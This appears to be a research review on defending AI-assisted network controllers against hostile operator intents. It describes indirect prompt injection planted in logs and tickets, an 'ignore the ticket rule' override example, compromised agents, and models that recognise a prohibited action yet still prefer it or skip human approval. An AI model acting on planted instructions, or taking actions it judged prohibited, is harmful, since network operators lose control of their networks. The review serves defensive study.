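# Adversarial operator instructions to AI-assisted network controllers: rejection rates, residual risk and where the defence sits

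## How an operator's instruction reaches the network, and how it can be hostile

In intent-based networking, the operator states what a computer network should achieve and software works out the settings for each device. In the older practice, engineers configure routers, switches and firewalls one at a time and struggle to keep thousands of settings consistent with one another and with the services customers pay for.

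*Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines an intent as a set of goals and outcomes, declared without specifying how to reach them. The document, RFC 9315, comes from the Internet Research Task Force, a research body that works alongside the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and is not an IETF standard. One of its examples is an instruction to steer traffic from one region away from a second region unless the traffic is going there. An instruction to give an interface an IP address is not an intent, because it is device configuration. A firewall rule that denies traffic to a block of addresses is not an intent either.

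Research on language models uses "intent" more loosely. *NetIntent* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2025) counts instructions to forward, block or prioritise particular traffic as intents. In this wider sense, an operator intent is any instruction, usually in plain language, that states what the network should achieve and leaves the configuration to the system.

Software can act on such an instruction only if it can change the network, which software-defined networking makes possible. It moves decisions about where traffic goes from the forwarding devices to a central program, the controller. The controller installs flow rules, each with a priority, a description of the traffic it matches, and an action such as forward or drop. Operators who write these rules by hand must use a structured format such as JSON, which is slow and error-prone. Hossain and Aljoby use a language model to generate the rules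 from a plain sentence for two widely used controllers, OpenDaylight and ONOS.

In an AI-assisted network controller, a language model turns intents into proposed changes, and other software checks and applies them. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from Nokia Bell Labs, builds its reference architecture on the separation between proposing a change and executing it. The survey distinguishes what a system can infer, what it can verify and what it has authority to execute, and points out that interpreting instructions better does not settle when an operator should trust software to change the network.

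Engineers have proposed three places for the defence against hostile, misleading or impossible instructions. The language model itself can refuse them. A second evaluator, either a separate model or a trained classifier, can assess the intent or the proposed change before anything is carried out. The third option is a deterministic verifier, which is ordinary software that checks a proposal against fixed rules, a model of the network or authorisation records, and always gives the same result for the same input.

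### One instruction, from sentence to routing table

*Validated Intent Compilation for Constrained Routing in LEO Mega-Constellations* (Li, 2026) is a preprint about a simulated network of 400 low-orbit satellites that relay traffic to one another. It gives the example of an operator typing "reroute financial traffic away from polar links under 80 ms". Links near the poles drop out periodically as the satellites move, so an operator has an ordinary reason to keep financial traffic off them.

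A language model receives the sentence with the output format and six worked examples. It returns an intermediate representation, a typed, structured form of the intent between the plain language and the device configuration. Li's version has seven fields: the traffic concerned, the hard constraints, the soft constraints, any triggering events, the weights of competing objectives, a priority, and a fallback policy for when the router cannot meet the hard constraints. For the polar instruction, the model has to select flows of the class "financial", add a constraint to avoid links above some latitude, and set an 80-millisecond ceiling for the selected flows.

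The operator gave no latitude, so the model has to supply one, and its choice can turn an innocent instruction into a damaging proposal without any attacker. One of Li's sample intents sets the cut-off for polar links at 75 degrees, which would remove nothing from the simulated constellation because its orbits never go beyond 53 degrees. In a routing test Li set the cut-off at 45 degrees, and only 24% of origin–destination pairs stayed connected. The constraint also affects more than the financial traffic the operator mentioned, because Li's system applies it by removing the links from the map on which it computes all routes.

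A deterministic verifier then checks that the proposal has the required fields, that the satellites and traffic classes exist, that the numbers are within range and that the constraints do not contradict one another. Finally, it searches for a route that satisfies all the constraints. If it rejects the proposal, its error messages go back to the model, which gets up to three more attempts. Once a proposal passes, the system converts it into masks over satellites and links, plus a deadline for the chosen traffic. The router then computes new tables using the satellites and links that remain, and in an operating network the change would take effect at this point.

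A designer can put a check at several points along this path, and the information available differs at each.

| Where the check sits | What it works from | What that information leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| At the language model, before or during translation | The wording of the instruction and any other text the model reads | Whether the network can comply; whether the sender has permission |
| After translation | The structured proposal | What the operator originally wrote, unless the system passes it along |
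| Against the network state | The proposal, the topology, spare capacity, rules already in force | Who approved the change, and for what purpose |
| Against the authorisation record | The proposal, the sender's permissions, approved change requests | Whether the approved change will do damage |

The second row matters because a verifier that receives "avoid links above 45 degrees" cannot tell that the operator wrote "polar" and meant 75. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this as a loss of meaning along the pipeline in their IETF draft, *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*. They want a record of the original constraints to travel with the derived commands until the commands are checked.

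They also compare where to put the checks. A single check at the device that executes the command is simple, but it fails if an attacker bypasses it, and it gives no early warning. Checks at every step catch trouble sooner, but a compromised step can't be trusted to check itself. They prefer to record the facts at the earliest point where anyone can verify them, pass them along in a form that intermediaries can't alter undetected, and treat the final check at the executing device as decisive.

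Checking can also continue after the change. Clemm and colleagues devote half of the intent life cycle to assurance. In this half, software runs a loop without a human, monitoring the network, comparing its behaviour with the stored intents and correcting any drift. They also recommend automatic detection of harmful behaviour and a way to roll back to a safe state. But the loop treats the stored intents as what the operator wants, so if a hostile intent gets into the store, the loop will keep restoring the attacker's configuration whenever something disturbs it.

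### Four kinds of bad instruction

An infeasible intent is one that the network cannot physically or logically satisfy. Li's example is a demand for a 30-millisecond connection between São Paulo and New York when the path with the fewest hops takes about 63 milliseconds. Such a request need not be malicious; a sales team may have promised the connection. Some requests are infeasible only because of existing reservations, as when a bandwidth reservation would fit on an empty link but not alongside those already there. To recognise these, a check needs the network's current state as well as its map.

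A self-contradictory intent contains two requests that cannot both be met, such as switching off a satellite and routing traffic through it. The structured proposal is enough to detect the conflict, because two of its lines contradict each other.

Other instructions are feasible but unauthorised. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) gives the case of a broad access rule that includes a subgroup that an earlier policy had excluded. For example, the security team might have barred contractors from a file server, and a lab manager might then request access for the whole engineering group, which includes some contractors. The devices can carry that traffic, so only a person or program with access to the standing policies and the group membership list can find the violation. The paper also describes a forwarding rule that sends traffic across an untrusted segment of the network.

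Finally, some instructions are feasible and authorised in form but still harmful. One of Li's adversarial tests is a command to disable 19 of the constellation's 20 orbital planes. An engineer authorised to take planes out for maintenance may well be authorised to issue each part of that command. On a ground network, a single flow rule can have the same effect. Hossain and Aljoby include an example in a table of rule conflicts adapted from earlier work. A new rule, valid in every field, drops traffic from an office subnet to a particular server at priority 63 and overrides a priority 61 rule that forwards the same traffic.

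The polar instruction could belong here too, if the sender can tap a link at lower latitudes and wants the bank's traffic to pass over it. The wording, proposal, network state and permission would be the same as in the honest case. Only facts about the sender would differ, and none of the checks in the table receives those facts.

An adversarial intent is one that someone wrote or altered to make the controller do something harmful or unauthorised. Such intents overlap only partly with the four kinds. Infeasible and contradictory instructions often come from honest people, and an attacker gains little from a command the network cannot carry out, unless the failure triggers something useful to the attacker, such as a fallback that relaxes other constraints. A system that rejects every impossible request has therefore not shown that it can stop attacks.

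### Where hostile instructions come from

A malicious insider is the oldest case. Clemm and colleagues warn that an inside attacker could forge intent statements, which may disable security mechanisms and enable larger attacks. An insider may not need to forge anything, because they hold real permissions and know which requests look routine.

Someone with an operator's stolen credentials has the same powers as the operator and usually less local knowledge. The two look alike to the controller unless another signal, such as an unfamiliar device or an unusual hour, exposes the thief.

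The sender may also be software. Jiang and colleagues use the term "intent originator" for any user, application or AI agent that produces an intent, as distinct from anything that only forwards one. They describe a malicious application that fakes an intent from the user, and a compromised agent in the middle of a chain that alters a command but leaves it superficially coherent. In a third case, which involves no forgery, a program running unattended in the background issues a high-impact request under its own name, and the receiving system never checks whether the program was entitled to make it.

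An attacker can work through an honest operator. For example, a caller claims to be from a customer's operations desk, reports a fault and asks for a firewall exception. The operator believes the change is needed and types the request from a genuine account.

An attacker can also leave the operator's request untouched and use indirect prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in material the language model reads while it works, such as a ticket or a log. This works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Planting the text can be easy. Many systems log the username of every failed login, so anyone who can reach the login page can write a sentence into the log. When an operator then asks why a server is slow, the model fetches the log and reads a planted line stating that the security team has approved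 the removal of a filter. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack on network operations, plants such text in tickets, alerts, logs, runbooks and chat messages. It also includes real approvals, which are change tickets whose trusted metadata confirm that a high-impact action is within scope. Trusted metadata are authorisation facts held in a system that the attacker is assumed to be unable to alter, so a check can compare the planted claim with them.

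### Why a verified sender is not enough

Network operators already have good tools, such as encrypted channels and digital certificates, for verifying who sent a message and protecting it in transit. Yan and colleagues, in an individual IETF draft of April 2026 on networks of AI agents, observe that these tools do not protect the semantic content of an intent. Of the sources above, authentication stops only the application that forges the user's identity. It does not stop the insider or the misled operator, whose identities are genuine, or the thief, as long as the stolen credentials work. With planted text, the authenticated request is harmless and the hostile part enters later, through an unsigned file. Encryption does not stop a compromised agent in the middle of a chain, because it protects the message only between machines and the agent receives it decrypted.

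Jiang and colleagues treat authentication as one of nine requirements. They place it in admission control, the step that decides whether to let an intent into the system at all. That decision depends on the intent's verified origin, whether the originator may request the service, and consent where the action needs it. They argue that admission control has to come early because facts such as which application produced the intent, or whether a person was present at the screen, can typically be verified only on the originating device. For irreversible or high-impact actions they add explicit user consent, but warn that in some agent frameworks the agent itself decides when to ask for human approval, so a misbehaving agent can avoid asking. Validating the intent's content is a separate requirement that applies even when the sender's identity has been proven.

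This draft is the most systematic treatment of the problem submitted to the IETF so far. The current version, 03, dates from 22 June 2026 and expires on 24 December 2026 unless its four authors, all at Huawei, renew it. The IETF's tracker listed the previous version, *Security Considerations for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* of 3 June, as an individual submission with no publication stream, which means that no working group had adopted it. The draft specifies no protocol or message format and reports no experiments, so a designer can use it to decide what to check but not to judge how well any check works.

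### Tests that leave the attacker out

Many evaluations of intent translation do not include an attacker. Zhang, Hu and Gu assume a "benign but fallible insider", a legitimate operator who cannot know every standing policy in a large network, and explicitly exclude adversarial intent injection. Of the 2,224 synthetic samples in their benchmark, 437 contain a violation, and these violations represent accidents: a permission that is too broad, a route through the wrong segment, or an overcommitted link. Hossain and Aljoby test 33 open-source models on translating intents into flow rules and finding conflicts between pairs of rules, neither of which depends on the sender's motive. Li adds 15 adversarial tests to a synthetic benchmark of 240 intents, but 15 cases are too few to estimate any rate precisely.

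The omission is defensible for work on translation, and some of the results carry over. An over-broad access rule is equally dangerous whether a careless manager or a thief asked for it, and a check that catches one proposal should catch the other if the two are identical. They may differ, though, because an attacker with several attempts can reword the request until one version gets through, while honest mistakes do not adapt to the check. A miss rate measured on honest mistakes is therefore a poor guide to the rate under attack, and is more likely to be too low than too high.

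## The view that the language model should refuse harmful instructions

If the language model refuses a hostile instruction, no proposal reaches the later checks. The model is also the only component certain to receive the operator's full wording. In Li's satellite example, it could have asked which latitude the operator meant by "polar". *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of AI agents, allows three responses to an ambiguous objective: asking for clarification, choosing a conservative reading, or passing the request to a person. It also requires a record of what the sender stated and what the software inferred, so a guessed latitude would be recorded as inferred.

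A model can also respond to a harmful purpose that no rule covers. Suppose an operator asks which links carry a bank's traffic, then which links lack encryption, then asks to move the bank's traffic onto the unencrypted links to balance the load. A rule that checks each request separately would allow all three, but a model that sees the whole conversation might notice that the operator could be trying to expose the bank's traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports significant gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. So training can improve a model's reading of intent across messages. The routing case may be harder, because honest engineers make the same requests.

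*Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) proposes putting a language model at the centre of mobile network control. It argues that business goals, service contracts and compliance duties are written in prose, which the specialised predictive models in today's networks cannot read. A model that can read a contract might also notice that a request breaches it. But the paper calls for research on formal verification and on defences against prompt injection, so it does not propose relying on the model's judgement alone.

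Mistaken refusals block legitimate work, since engineers disable links and open firewalls for good reasons every day. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was less likely to refuse harmless ones.

### How developers produce refusal

Much of the behaviour comes from training. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to generate malicious instructions, and trains its models to resist them while still completing the legitimate task. Without the requirement to complete the task, a model could resist every planted instruction by refusing to read tickets.

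The builder of a controller can put the same system instructions before every request, such as a rule never to remove a filter without an approved change ticket. The model follows these instructions because of its training, and nothing enforces them.

An instruction hierarchy determines which instructions a language model should follow when they conflict. System and developer instructions take priority over the user's, and text from third parties has no authority to redirect the task. If an operator types "ignore the ticket rule", the model should still follow the developer's rule. OpenAI calls such an attempt a direct injection.

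The hierarchy works only if the model can tell where text came from. Microsoft therefore uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted input apart, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes. In a controller, the software could put markers around every log line and tell the model to treat the text between them as data. The markers are still text in the same stream as the instructions, so they make confusion less likely but don't rule it out. *NetInjectBench* tests prompt-level defences of this kind on network operations.

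Grounding addresses a different failure, in which the model invents a service or a setting. To make this less likely, the software gives the model a list of what the network offers.

### What grounding achieved, and what rejected the impossible requests

In *Intent-Driven 6G Service Orchestration*, Martins, Mokrushin and colleagues (2026) tested grounding at Ericsson on a system that turns requests into service orders. The system searches a catalogue for matching services, and a language model writes the request as a structured intent. One ordinary program checks the intent's form, and another compares its numbers with the ranges each service can deliver. A request for cloud gaming with at most 10 milliseconds of delay fits the "Pro Gaming" profile (5 to 10 milliseconds) but not "Casual Gaming" (50 to 100 milliseconds).

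The team ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in three sizes each (nano, mini and full), five times on each input. They report 930 runs, although the configurations they list add up to 990.

Their "adversarial" prompts mentioned a property missing from the catalogue rather than giving hostile instructions. For example, a customer might ask for gaming with a high frame rate when the catalogue has no entry for frame rate. Ungrounded models tended to invent a frame-rate constraint, which no service could satisfy. A run succeeded if it ended in a valid order for the right service, so a refusal counted as a failure. The results therefore measure resistance to confusion, and a controller that scored 100% might still carry out malicious instructions.

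When the software listed the available properties in the prompt, success on these cases rose from 61% to 87%, which the paper reports as a 26-point fall in hallucinations. Martins and colleagues say this gain is larger than the gain from scaling model size alone. That is true for GPT-5, where moving from the nano to the full model without the list added 10 points, but not for GPT-4.1, where it added 35. The 120 adversarial runs also imply a sample of only four prompts, so a single prompt could move a model's score by 25 points.

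GPT-5 sometimes avoided the frame-rate trap by dropping the request for very low latency as well. The order then passed every check but specified less than the customer had asked for. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* warns against silently removing constraints in this way. In a controller, the dropped constraint could be the one that kept traffic off an untrusted link.

Trantzas (2026) found in *An Agentic Framework for Intent Co-Creation in 6G NaaS* that open models followed instructions well but often failed to turn detailed intents into valid catalogue orders without hallucinating.

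The best-looking result in the Ericsson study is the rejection of every infeasible request, such as a video conference for at least 5,000 participants. These rejections came from the feasibility check rather than the language model. The model wrote each request as a structured intent, and the check found no service in the catalogue that could meet it. Even with GPT-4.1-nano, the system rejected every infeasible request, although it succeeded on only 52% of ordinary feasible ones. The 90 plain-language runs behind this result used only three prompts.

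### What five models neutralised on a smart lamp

*Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) tested language models with adversarial prompts. The protocol places a program called a bridge between a language model and a small device, and the bridge checks each command before it reaches the hardware. The device in the test was a smart lamp with functions to set the brightness, set a text label and reboot. Because a wrong brightness harms nobody, the test shows more about how models respond to bad requests than about what those requests could do to a network.

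Yang wrote 60 prompts in six categories and ran each three times on five models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax. The models produced 675 usable commands, which Yang fed to the bridge and three other validators.

The models themselves corrected most of the bad numbers. When asked to set the brightness to 200, they usually sent 100, the maximum, so the bridge rejected only 11% of the commands in the out-of-range category. It rejected 6% in the confused-units category.

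The models did much worse on permissions. In the category for actions beyond the session's rights, they issued 138 reboot commands, and the bridge blocked all of them because the session had no permission to reboot. A request to reboot a lamp looks ordinary, and its wording doesn't show whether the session has permission, which was recorded in a token that the bridge checks.

The prompt-injection category produced 160 commands, seven of which were reboots. In the other 153, the model wrote the attacker's text into the lamp's label, which Yang describes as absorbing the injection. That description is generous, because one of the attackers' goals was to inflate the label, so some of the 153 may have done what the attacker wanted. On a network, a harmless-looking label could also pass the injection on. If a model copies hostile text into a router port's description, the next model to read it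 receives the injection again.

Yang's data cannot show how often the models refused outright, because he excluded replies that contained no command. Subtracting the number of commands from the number of trials does not give the number of refusals either. The 150 trials with injection prompts produced 160 commands, so some replies must have contained more than one.

### Injection results for frontier models

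Yang left closed frontier models for later work, and these models have improved quickly. OpenAI tests its models with attacks from GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Astra card gives those for its successor. Anthropic uses a benchmark it developed with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. The Japanese technology site TechFeed describes it as 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces.

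Two further sets of figures give results for the model separately from the safeguards around it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8, and VentureBeat also covered the earlier Opus 4.6.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
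| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, no safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% on one attempt, 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (results of August 2026) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% on average |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% on average |

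Only rows from the same test are comparable. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by more than half in about two months, and OpenAI's average failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier value. OpenAI reports that Astra is 99.99% resistant to direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though that result may reflect safeguards as well as the model's own resistance.

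These are strong results, and judging refusal by the lamp test alone would underrate it. However, they are developers' reports on their own products. OpenAI trained and tested Astra against GPT-Red, so the test used an attacker already seen in training. The browser figures for Opus 4.8 show how much of the protection can come from outside the model.

A larger gap is that the tests in the table plant instructions in outside content, so they do not measure what happens when a genuine operator, or a thief with the operator's password, asks for something harmful in ordinary words. Direct-injection tests are closer to this case, but they test whether a user can override a higher-ranking instruction. They do not cover an insider who asks to move the bank's traffic when the developer never wrote a rule about it.

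### The same model can refuse and comply

A language model chooses its words by probability, so the same request can produce a refusal on one occasion and a configuration on the next. Designers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which Martins and colleagues set to zero. That makes the output more repeatable for identical text, but an attacker can change the text. Against Opus 4.6, an attack that succeeded less than a fifth of the time on the first attempt had succeeded in more than three quarters of cases by the 200th.

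The setting affects the rejection rate as much as the number of attempts does. VentureBeat reports that the same model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. A network controller might resemble that environment, which has fixed formats and few tools, or it might be closer to the graphical interface if the model reads dashboards and tickets. Only a test on the controller itself would show which. An operator who later switches to a cheaper model would have to repeat the test, because refusal behaviour differs between models.

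Another objection is that a model may recognise harm and still cause it. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on scenarios in which an action was possible but prohibited by a stated policy on a matter such as approval, consent or code review. In one version of each scenario, the model had to answer ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other, it had to choose its next action from a list of tool calls.

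Chen and colleagues counted how often, in 60 test scenarios, a model correctly answered BLOCK but still assigned the prohibited call a higher probability than the alternatives. This happened 16 times with Qwen3-32B, 35 times with Mistral Small 3.2 and all 60 times with Gemma 3 27B. They did not let the models carry out the actions, so these counts are not rates of executed harm.

They then looked for the cause inside the models and found that information about safety was still present when the model chose an action. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states during judgement could separate safe from unsafe cases using the states during action, imperfectly but well above chance. However, this information had little influence on the choice. Altering the internal state to push the verdict towards BLOCK moved the preference for the action only 1.0% to 3.6% as far as an equally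 large alteration aimed at the action itself.

Adding an externally supplied BLOCK verdict to the prompt strongly shifted the preference in all three models. This suggests designing a controller to ask the model for a verdict in a separate step, with ordinary software halting the change whenever the verdict is BLOCK. The software would then act on the model's assessment of the request even if the model disregarded that assessment when choosing an action.

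### Whether better models answer the objections

Defenders of refusal can reply that Chen and colleagues studied open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, which are much less capable than frontier models. OpenAI scores its models' actions as well as their text, and reports that Astra avoided harmful actions better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Ericsson study offers similar evidence on a small scale, since GPT-5-nano matched the full GPT-4.1 on the confusing prompts.

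The trend weakens any objection that rests on a particular failure rate, but it helps less if the controller does not run a frontier model. Gajjar and Shah propose large models for decisions that can take longer than a second, but small, heavily compressed ones for control loops between 10 milliseconds and a second. Hossain and Aljoby tested only open-source models for writing flow rules. An operator who picks such a model for speed, cost or confidentiality cannot assume that it resists harmful instructions as well as Astra does.

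Reading a request more accurately also does not give a model facts that are missing from the text, such as permissions or spare capacity. The models in the lamp test could not infer from a reboot request that the session lacked permission, and a more capable model could not either. A designer could let the model look up such facts in trusted records, but ordinary code can check the request against the same records, and rewording the request does not change the code's result.

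## The view that a second evaluator should judge the instruction or the proposal

The model that translates an operator's instruction has to complete the task and also recognise when it shouldn't, whereas a second evaluator only has to judge whether the task should go ahead. Its designer can test it on that one question, choose a different model for it, and decide what it reads. The translating model may need a whole ticket to diagnose a fault, but the evaluator can often work from just the operator's request and the proposed change, which keeps text planted in the ticket away from it. In *NetInjectBench*, a two-pass judge that never received the untrusted text cut unsafe actions from 82.5% to 10.0%.

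Like the translating model, an evaluator that is itself a language model can also respond to a harmful purpose that no fixed rule covers.

### Threats that fixed rules cannot separate

In *AgentTrust*, a different paper from the smart-lamp test, Yang (2026) measured how much this matters for software agents that send commands to servers, databases and cloud services. A rule can catch some dangerous commands, such as one that erases a disk, because they contain a recognisable string. Whether other commands are dangerous depends on their purpose. An engineer who reads a stored password to fix a failing service may type the same command as a thief, so a rule that blocks it would stop both.

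Yang started with 170 rules and wrote more for cloud systems after studying development examples of the same threats. On a held-out set of 189 actions, the additions raised accuracy from 48% to 56%. The gain came in categories with recognisable strings, such as cloud credentials, where accuracy rose from 40% to 70%. Accuracy stayed at 29% on database actions, 50% on software packages and 59% on monitoring commands. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, accuracy in those three categories was 86%, 80% and 78%.

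| Evaluator | Accuracy | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 48.1% | 22.4% (13 of 58) | 52.9% (46 of 87) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% (1 of 58) | 4.6% (4 of 87) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0% | 2.3% (2 of 87) |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% (4 of 58) | 1.1% (1 of 87) |

The counts in brackets are inferred from the published percentages. A harmless action counts as flagged if it drew a warning, a referral to a person or a block. A dangerous action counts as missed if it went ahead, with or without a warning. A weaker judge from DeepSeek flagged 31% of the harmless actions, more than the rules did.

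This is the best evidence for a judge, but it comes from a single-author preprint, and the test set has only about two dozen actions in each category. The rules also did far better on familiar material, scoring 95.4% on a separate set of 630 actions. The argument about identical commands applies to the judge as well. If the engineer and the thief type the same command, a judge that reads only the command cannot distinguish them. A second evaluator's usefulness to a network controller therefore depends heavily on what else the designer lets it read, such as the earlier conversation or an open fault ticket.

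### A classifier on incoming intents

An evaluator can sit as early as the point where intents enter the system. Izuazu, Bensalem and Jukan (2025), in *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection*, put a trained classifier there to detect legitimate intents that an attacker has intercepted and altered. The classifier, built with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, uses measurements of network events rather than the wording of the intent. These include an event's duration, the amount of data it moves, the time since the previous event, and how far it departs from the average of a recent window of about 50 events.

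The data are 10,000 records from Sichuan Telecom in China. Izuazu and colleagues turned 30 of them into simulated attacks by raising the duration, the data volume or both to between 1.5 and 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. They then trained the classifier on four fifths of the records and compared it with five other standard classifiers.

The test set held 2,000 records, of which six were attacks. The classifier caught four, missed two and raised no false alarms on the 1,994 normal records. Four out of six is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. The paper's results table gives a recall (the share of attacks caught) of 94.33%, but four out of six is 66.7%, and averaging the rates for attacks and normal records gives 83.3%. The table also gives an accuracy of 99.71%, but a program that accepted every intent would have scored 99.7%. With so few attacks,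 the ranking of the six classifiers means little. The false-alarm result rests on far more data, although the normal records came from the same source as the training data.

The paper places the detector before the network acts on the intent, but it defines duration as the total elapsed time of an event and volume as the total data transferred, which a controller can measure only afterwards. The controller could use the requested duration instead, but Izuazu and colleagues did not test that separately. The simulated attacks are also easy for this kind of detector in one respect, because they change the quantities that the classifier examines. The detector would miss an intent that sends a bank's usual traffic over a tapped link at the usual hour and in the usual volume.

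### A model that screens the controller's inputs

PROMPTGUARD works on text and protects Open RAN, an approach to mobile networks in which operators can combine radio equipment from several vendors and control it with software. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two controllers in such a network. One hosts applications for decisions that take longer than a second. The other, the near-real-time controller, hosts applications called xApps, which typically work in loops of 10 milliseconds to one second.

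Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *PROMPTGUARD* (2026), built an xApp that reads each prompt before it reaches a language model in the near-real-time controller. The protected model divides radio capacity between slices, which are virtual networks that share the same equipment. PROMPTGUARD uses another language model to separate the prompt into descriptions, such as a slice's requested data rate, and commands. It then estimates the probability that a command falls outside the set the operator has allowed. If the estimate reaches 0.7, PROMPTGUARD can remove the command and forward the descriptions, isolate the source, or bypass the protected model and allocate capacity with a fixed formula.

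This separation suits measurements and logs, which should not contain orders. It helps less with an operator's typed request, which is itself an order, so the outcome there depends entirely on how well the operator has defined the allowed set. It can also miss false telemetry, one of the three attack types the paper lists, because a false reading can be purely descriptive and contain no command for the filter to find.

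Wang and colleagues tested the system on a small radio testbed with two user devices, the more important of which was meant to receive 30 megabits per second. After the attack began, that device kept 25 with PROMPTGUARD, but its rate didn't recover properly under any of the three baselines. One baseline flagged text that a language model found improbable, another watched for unstable outputs, and the third had no detection. The test shows that screening can preserve service during an attack, but not how often, because the paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Wang and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the filter for later work. They claim that the filter respects Open RAN's time limits but report no measured delay. Their design calls for a lightweight local model, whereas the experiment used GPT-4o through a remote service.

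Such a filter may work better if it is given the protected system's purpose. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) compared classifiers on general AI agents using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. A language model that read only the untrusted input scored 41%, and PIGuard, a dedicated detector of prompt injection, scored 36.8%. Adding the agent's raw configuration and stated purpose raised the language model's score to 50%, and replacing both with an extracted profile of the agent's purpose and limits raised it to 72%. For a network controller, a comparable profile might state that the assistant diagnoses faults and never changes access rules. However, even the best score leaves many errors, and the experiment did not involve networks.

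### A model that compares the proposal with the request

An evaluator placed after translation can check whether the proposed change is what the operator asked for. Bimo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN*, divide the work between two language models. A profiling agent, built on the small Qwen3-4B model, extracts a structured intent from the conversation. An evaluator agent, built on a Llama-based model with 49 billion parameters, compares that intent with the whole conversation and looks for missing fields, invented details and unsupported requests. If it finds an error, it sends back only that point for correction. Once the intent passes, the system writes it into a contract that names the slice, the size of the change and the mechanism for making it. A separate application then uses past radio performance to check whether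 the network can reach the target.

On 500 generated instructions, the framework translated 499 correctly. The baseline, in which the 49-billion-parameter model translated alone and sent its output straight to the network, translated 484 correctly. Some of the baseline's 16 errors were valid policies with the wrong meaning, the kind of error that justifies using an evaluator. The rest were formatting errors, which an ordinary format check could have caught. The paper doesn't report how many there were of each. The evaluator made the framework slower than the baseline on instructions that needed one round (11.8 seconds against 8.5), but the framework was faster on those that needed three or more.

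Bimo and colleagues say that the framework eliminates harmful executions, by which they mean mistranslations. They describe no adversarial intents in the test set, so the 499 successes do not measure how often the framework resists attack. In one demonstration, an operator asks the system to halve the throughput of a slice, and the system lowers it from about 12 megabits per second to 6. If a malicious insider typed the same sentence, the contract would match the request just as well, and the evaluator would have no grounds to reject it. Comparing the proposal with the request is more useful against planted text. If an operator asks why a server is slow and planted text leads the system to propose removing a filter, the proposal would fail the comparison because the operator did not ask for that.

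To catch a harmful request that the model has translated faithfully, the evaluator must compare the proposal with something besides the request. In the NetInspector study, Zhang and colleagues asked language models whether a proposed policy violated any standing security policy. Fine-tuned models translated instructions well but missed 35% to 48% of the violations. Some of these were hidden by differences in vocabulary, such as "ssh" in one policy and "secure shell" in another. Others depended on which users belonged to which groups. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models could reason about the policies but couldn't reliably find the relevant facts in a large description of the network.

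Their remedy makes the model retrieve those facts from a live representation of the network before it decides. It lowered the miss rate by more than 30 percentage points according to the paper's list of contributions, but the abstract gives the figure as "over 30%", which could mean a smaller drop. The measurement study used models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 generation, so current models may miss fewer violations.

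### Running the rules before the judge

Calling a judge for every action takes time and can make the results worse. In the first version of AgentTrust, a judge that reviewed every action the rules had not blocked raised the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 9.0% and cut overall accuracy to 88.0%. In the second version, the judge can only make a verdict stricter, and only when its stated confidence is high enough. On the set of 630 actions, this design with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced missed dangerous actions from 6.1% to 0.9% and left false alarms at 2.1%. On the unfamiliar set of 189, it scored about 78% against 85% for the judge alone, because the judge could not withdraw false alarms the rules had already raised.

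*SIEVE*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, uses a different order of authority to defend general AI agents against indirect prompt injection. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model turns the user's request into a graph of expected steps that also records where each value should come from. If the user asks to transfer $50, the graph fixes the amount at 50. Ordinary code then compares each proposed action with the graph. Actions that match go ahead, and the code sends the rest to a language-model judge. These include actions that contradict the graph and actions the code can't resolve, for example because a value is buried in a free-form document.

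The judge scores whether the action is necessary for the user's task. That score carries 70% of the weight in a total that also includes the action's relevance, the reliability of its source and the damage a mistake could do. A total of 0.5 or less blocks the action, 0.8 or more approves it, and anything in between goes to the user.

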